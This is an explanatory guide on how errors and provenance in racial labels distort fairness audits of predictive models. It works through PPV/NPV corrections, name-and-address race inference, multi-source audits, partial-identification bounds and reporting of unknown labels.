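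Documentation may not stop people from using a faulty label. Researchers kept using the faulty sex variable in German Credit after a report had exposed it, though the report was a separate document that people could download the data without opening. A provenance record in the same file is harder to miss, particularly if the column names include part of it. An engineer who loads "race_self_reported_2024" and "race_seen_by_deputy_2025" has to choose between them before writing any further code.

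## Using the records in training and fairness audits

An engineer who has both a self-reported race column and an observed one can choose which to use, and can also check whether the model does better or worse on people whose two labels differ. An auditor who has only a single column headed "race" can't make that check, and so can't tell how far a measured gap between groups is from the true one.

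### How label errors change a measured gap

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its diagnostic model makes more mistakes for patients who identify with a particular group. Of its 10,000 patients, 2,000 identify with the group. An observer labelled everyone by sight.

| | Identify with the group | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as members | 1,400 | 160 | 1,560 |
| Recorded as non-members | 600 | 7,840 | 8,440 |
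| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) of these labels is the share of people recorded as members of the group who identify with it, here 1,400 / 1,560, or 89.7%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people recorded as non-members who do not identify with it, here 7,840 / 8,440, or 92.9%.

Let m be the model's error rate for patients who identify with the group and n its error rate for everyone else. Assume for now that the observer's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's mistakes, so that the 600 members the observer missed have the same error rate, m, as the 1,400 recorded correctly. Likewise, the 160 people wrongly recorded as members have the error rate n. The model's error rate among recorded members is then a mixture:

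PPV × m + (1 − PPV) × n

Among recorded non-members it is:

(1 − NPV) × m + NPV × n

Subtracting the second from the first gives the measured gap:

measured gap = (m − n) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

If the model is wrong for 30% of patients who identify with the group and 20% of the others, the true gap in error rates is 10 percentage points. PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.826, so the auditor measures a gap of 8.3 points. The audit misses about a sixth of the true gap even though the observer labelled 92.4% of patients correctly.

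The same error rates shrink a measured gap more when the group is small. Suppose an equally skilled observer works in a city where only 200 of 10,000 patients identify with the group. The observer again recognises 70% of them (140) and wrongly records 2% of the others as members (196). PPV falls to 41.7%, so most of the recorded members are errors, and a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 4.1. Because PPV and NPV depend on the group's share of patients, an auditor can't use values from a study done somewhere else, even if the same people assigned the labels in the same way.

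### When the errors are related to the outcome

The formula fails if the model treats the missed members differently from the recorded ones. This could easily happen if, for example, the observer missed mainly patients with lighter skin and the model relies on a device that works better on lighter skin.

Throughout the table below, the model is wrong for 30% of the 2,000 patients who identify with the group and for 20% of everyone else. Only the distribution of its mistakes within the group changes.

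| Error rate for the 1,400 recorded members | Error rate for the 600 missed members | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10 points | 8.3 points |
| 34.3% | 20% | 10 points | 12.8 points |
| 23.6% | 45% | 10 points | 1.4 points |

The same labels can therefore exaggerate a gap or almost hide it. PPV and NPV are identical in all three rows, so an auditor can't determine which row applies from the labels' accuracy alone.

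The 10-point gap is the correct one only because the hospital asked about patients who identify with the group. If it had asked whether the model makes more mistakes for people whom strangers see as members, the observer's labels would be the reference. The correct gap in the second row would then be 12.8 points, and an audit based on self-identification would understate it.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example of errors in race labels that are correlated with the lending decision. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who guesses race from address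 labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and measures a gap of 100 points.

They found a milder version of this in about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicant's race. Guessing race from the census tract exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. The exaggeration tended to grow as they required more confidence before assigning a label. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Those who kept a label lived mostly in highly segregated areas, where race and wealth are most closely correlated.

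### Inferring race from names

BISG, the method that estimates race from surnames and addresses, uses this formula:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the same product, summed over all races)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and that a particular neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of the country's White people and five in 10,000 of its Black people. For someone with that surname who lives there, multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood rate gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for Black, so the probability that the person is Black is 2.0 / 2.6, or 77%. Many users then record the person simply as Black.

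Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the proxy that also uses first names. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race and gave each one the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and gender. They then compared each racial group's average premium with that of White voters, using first self-reported race and then the proxy.

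| Group | Gap by self-reported race (dollars a month) | Gap expected from mixing alone | Gap by inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column extends the PPV and NPV formula to several groups. Each inferred group's average is a weighted average of the true groups' averages, with weights equal to each true group's share of the inferred group. About 74% of the voters whom the method labelled Black had reported being Black and 22% had reported being White, so mixing alone should have shrunk the Black–White gap by about a third. Instead, the gap grew by 29%. The method used postcodes to guess race, and premiums also depended on postcode, so a White voter in a mostly Black area was likely to get both the label Black and the higher premium typical of such areas.

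This is a severe test because, in the study, people of the same age and gender could have different premiums only if they lived in different places. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–White premium gap still differed between the two labels, at 1.74 dollars by self-reported race and 2.27 dollars by inferred race.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) also studied North Carolina voters. They labelled 19,998 voters by several methods and compared the labels with the race each voter had reported. A method that used only surnames labelled 82% of Black voters as White, since many Black and White Americans share surnames. Pipal and colleagues then used each set of labels to estimate the Black share of the sample and two gaps between White and Black voters.

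| Source of the labels | Black share of the sample | Gap in Democratic registration | Gap in average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 25.0% | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Surname only | 5.5% | 19.5 points | 1.2 years |
| pyethnicity, a classifier trained on voter files | 22.2% | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025 | 9.7% | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
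| BIRDiE, with surname and county | 22.3% | 54.1 points | 4.9 years |

Claude Haiku labelled only half of the voters in the four main groups. It was right about 89% of those it labelled, so it ranks best by the usual measure, but the voters it left unlabelled were not a random sample. The Black voters it marked "Unknown" averaged 55 years old, five years older than Black voters as a whole, so the voters it did label Black were unusually young. This more than doubled the apparent age gap. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, although their data can't confirm this.

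Filling in Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's made the estimated age gap almost exactly right, at 4.2 years, but made the estimated registration gap less accurate, lowering it to 26.7 points. Because the same labels can improve one estimate and worsen another, an auditor has to test them on the outcome of interest.

Haiku's labels also depended on the wording of the request. In a trial with 200 names, Haiku labeled 50% of them when given the standard wording. When the prompt described the task as academic research, Haiku labeled 82%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 61%. When the prompt asked about "ethnic or cultural background", Haiku labeled 1%. Auditors could not explain such differences from a provenance record that names the model but leaves out the prompt.

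BIRDiE estimates race and the outcome together, starting from BISG's probabilities, without assigning anyone a label. Its estimate of the registration gap was only 1.2 points too high. It assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, a name carries no further information about the outcome. It also needs sensible settings. When Pipal and colleagues let the pattern vary freely by county and gave BIRDiE only surnames, its estimate was off by 12 points. The study covers two outcomes in one state, and its sample deliberately contained equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters, so the sizes of these errors will differ elsewhere.

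### Auditing with labels from several sources

An auditor whose file combines several sources should calculate the gap in error rates between racial groups separately for each type of assigner before calculating it for the whole file. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, half of whom identify as Black and half as White. A model is wrong for 10% of patients in both groups at the first hospital and 30% in both groups at the second, perhaps because the second has older scanners. Patients at the first hospital chose their own labels. At the second, a clerk recorded 200 of the Black patients as Black and the other 300 as White.

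In the merged file, the model is wrong for 16% of the 700 patients labelled Black and 22% of the 1,300 labelled White. It seems to do worse for White patients, but an auditor who splits the file by assigner finds no gap at either hospital.

If the gap differs between sources, the labels may not be the cause, because the hospitals could differ in many other ways. A better test uses people who have both kinds of label. The auditor can calculate the gap among them with each label, and merge the sources only if the two results differ by less than a limit chosen in advance. High agreement between the labels isn't enough to justify merging the sources. In the hospital example, the observer's labels matched self-identification for 92.4% of patients, but the measured gap still ranged from 1.4 to 12.8 points.

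If few people have both labels, the auditor can collect a validation sample by asking some patients how they identify. The sample has to include recorded non-members, because the 600 people the observer missed are all among them. Among 800 randomly chosen non-members, about 57 would be missed members. If the model were wrong for 20% of those 57, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The auditor could then rule out a true error rate of 45% but not quite 30%, and would have to ask more people if the audit needed a precise correction.

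*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a paper on estimating race in health data, notes that self-reports of race are often missing for many people, and not at random. The auditor should at least check whether the model's error rate differs between patients who answered the survey and those who did not.

Sometimes a validation sample is impossible. A lender may know its decisions and its customers' surnames and addresses, and the census shows how race relates to surname and address, but no file contains both race and the lender's decisions. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that such data generally cannot determine the exact racial gap in decisions. They developed methods for calculating the narrowest range of gaps the data allow, and recommend reporting that range instead of a single figure. Ghazimatin,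 Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, proved that the fairness of rankings also cannot be assessed from inferred labels without further assumptions.

These ranges can be so wide that the audit alone does not show which group has the higher error rate. In the hospital audit that measured a gap of 8.3 points, the auditor might know that the observer missed 600 members of the group and wrongly recorded 160 other patients as members, but not who they were. If the model was right about all 600 and wrong about all 160, its error rate is 9 points lower for patients who identify with the group. If it was wrong about all 600 and right about all 160, its error rate is 38 points higher.

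In a segregated city, the range could be narrow enough to be useful. Suppose 100 people apply for loans in a neighbourhood that is 96% Black, and 40 are approved. Another 100 apply in a neighbourhood that is 96% White, and 70 are approved. If the applicants have the same racial mix as their neighbourhoods, an auditor can calculate, without guessing any individual's race, that the approval rate is between 22 and 38 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black applicants.

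### Keeping unknowns visible

Audit results should include a separate row for people without a racial label, showing how many there are and the model's error rate for them. If the rate is unusually high, the missing labels may be hiding a problem that an auditor would miss by dropping these people or spreading them across the known groups.

New York City law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to do part of this. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), they must publish a yearly summary of a bias audit, including the source of the data and the number of people whose category is unknown. The audit can't use inferred race. That rule avoids the errors that Pipal and colleagues measured, but it doesn't require anyone to check the remaining labels, which might come from a manager's guess rather than an applicant's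 answer.

The city also lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and label errors can push a group below that threshold. Suppose 250 of 10,000 applicants identify as Native American, but the file records 100 of them as White. The remaining 150 make up 1.5% of the data, so the audit can omit the group even though 2.5% of applicants identify as Native American.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes nine disclosures for auditors to make. These include how many labels are missing, whether they are more likely to be missing for some groups, and how each group's results compare with the overall result. The most unusual is a rerun baseline, which shows how much the results change when the audit is repeated with all the labels present and a different random seed.

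Tomar tested the idea on four prediction tasks built from US census survey data. In each audit, a program compared several ways of making a model fairer and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from these methods changed the recommendation 37% of the time, which is below the 54% baseline for rerunning the audit with complete labels.

The experiment is better evidence for rerunning audits than for treating missing labels as harmless. The reruns drew different samples of data as well as different random numbers, which inflated the baseline. Tomar also measured each model's fairness with the complete labels, which a real auditor with missing labels wouldn't have.

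### Mickel's retraining experiment

In the COMPAS experiment, Mickel compared six models that did not use race as an input. One was trained on all defendants and another on only Black and White defendants. The other four were trained on Hispanic defendants and either Black or White defendants, with or without people labelled Other. Overall accuracy ranged from 67.4% to 68.0%, while accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8% to 64.7%.

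The Hispanic result is very weak evidence that the choice of categories affects accuracy. Its percentages are consistent with a test group of 102 people, in which the worst models were correct for 63 people and the best for 66. Even if only those three predictions changed, chance alone could explain the difference. If each change were equally likely to improve or reduce accuracy, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

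The results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Every version was 100% accurate for Asian and Native American defendants, but the full dataset contains only 31 and 11 of them, respectively, and the test group would have included only a few.

The change of about seven points in the false positive rate for African-American defendants is more believable because it is based on hundreds of people. But the models trained without Black defendants flagged fewer people in every large group, probably because reoffending was less common in their training data, and that alone may explain the change.

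The experiment also changed who was in the training data without changing anyone's label. To show the effect of who assigned the labels, researchers would need to train a model twice on the same people, using self-reported labels in one run and observed labels in the other. They should then repeat both runs with several random seeds and test the resulting models on far more than 102 people per group.

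### Using racial labels in training

Developers should usually leave race out of a model's inputs. The old kidney formula caused problems by including it, and a label may also come from a different assigner once the model is in use. Suppose a clinic trains a model on patients' own answers, and an emergency department then runs it on labels that clerks have guessed. Salvador would be recorded as White at the clinic and perhaps as Black in the emergency department, so his predicted risk could change even though his health had not. A team with a strong case for using race as an input should check that the label comes from the same question and the same type of assigner in the training data and where the model is used.

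Leaving race out of a model doesn't make it fair, so auditors may need the labels. The team can keep them in a separate table that the training program cannot read. It should also hold back some of the validation sample until the end, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes an audit based on faulty labels may only be fitting it to the labels' errors.

Some teams also use racial labels during training to limit a gap between groups, although the finished model never receives anyone's race. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this when the labels contain errors, using the same formula as the hospital audit. If the hospital wants a true gap of at most 5 points, it should set the training limit to 5 × 0.826, or about 4.1 points, as measured with the observer's labels. If it set the limit to 5, the true gap could be as large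 as about 6 points.

The correction works only if the label errors are unrelated to everything else, including the outcome. One way to guarantee this is to introduce the errors at random. Lamy and colleagues suggest that an organisation could protect people's privacy by randomly flipping some labels before it releases a dataset, and publish the flipping rate so that users can correct for it. Flipping 27% of the labels would meet one common standard of privacy. The measured gap between two groups of equal size would then be 46% of the true gap. The provenance record would have to include the flipping rate, and the audit would need more people to be as precise as one that used the unflipped labels.

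A fairness method that ignores ordinary label errors can make results less fair. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) describes a simulation of choosing people from a pool in which 40% belonged to a minority. About 40% of the people labelled as minority members were not, compared with about 10% of those labelled as majority members. Tightening the fairness requirement made selections less fair when methods treated the labels as correct, but fairer when they accounted for the chance that each label was wrong. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) offers a similar approach for classifiers, with mathematical guarantees.

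Disagreement between labels can also be worth keeping. If two of three observers label Salvador Black and the third labels him Hispanic, a team modeling how strangers perceive faces can train the model to predict two-thirds Black and one-third Hispanic. A majority vote would discard the third observer's label. The team should keep Salvador's own answer, White, in a separate column and out of the average, so an auditor can check how the model treats people whose own label differs from the one strangers give them.

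These shares are less suitable for measuring gaps. Some auditors count a person with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black person and 0.3 of someone else. In the voter study, weighting people this way by inferred probabilities understated the registration gap by 58% to 81%, which was generally worse than giving each voter a single label.

### Signs that an audit has gone wrong

An auditor, or anyone reading an audit, should look more closely if any of these apply:

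- The size of a group in the file is far from its share of the population the file is supposed to cover. Surname labels put the Black share of the voter sample at 5.5% instead of 25%.
- The merged file shows a gap that does not appear in any of its sources.
- The gap changes sharply with a classifier's threshold or prompt.
- The program that guessed race used the same information as the decision under audit, as with postcodes and insurance premiums.
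- The number of people in the results is smaller than the number in the original file, and nobody explains the difference.
- A model is perfectly accurate for one group, which usually means that the group is tiny.
- A rerun with a different random seed changes the result as much as the effect the auditor is reporting.
- The auditor corrected for label errors with PPV and NPV from another place or period.
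- The auditor checked the racial labels but took the outcome for granted. People can reoffend without being caught, for example, and *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that plausible errors in COMPAS's outcome data could reverse the direction of some racial gaps.
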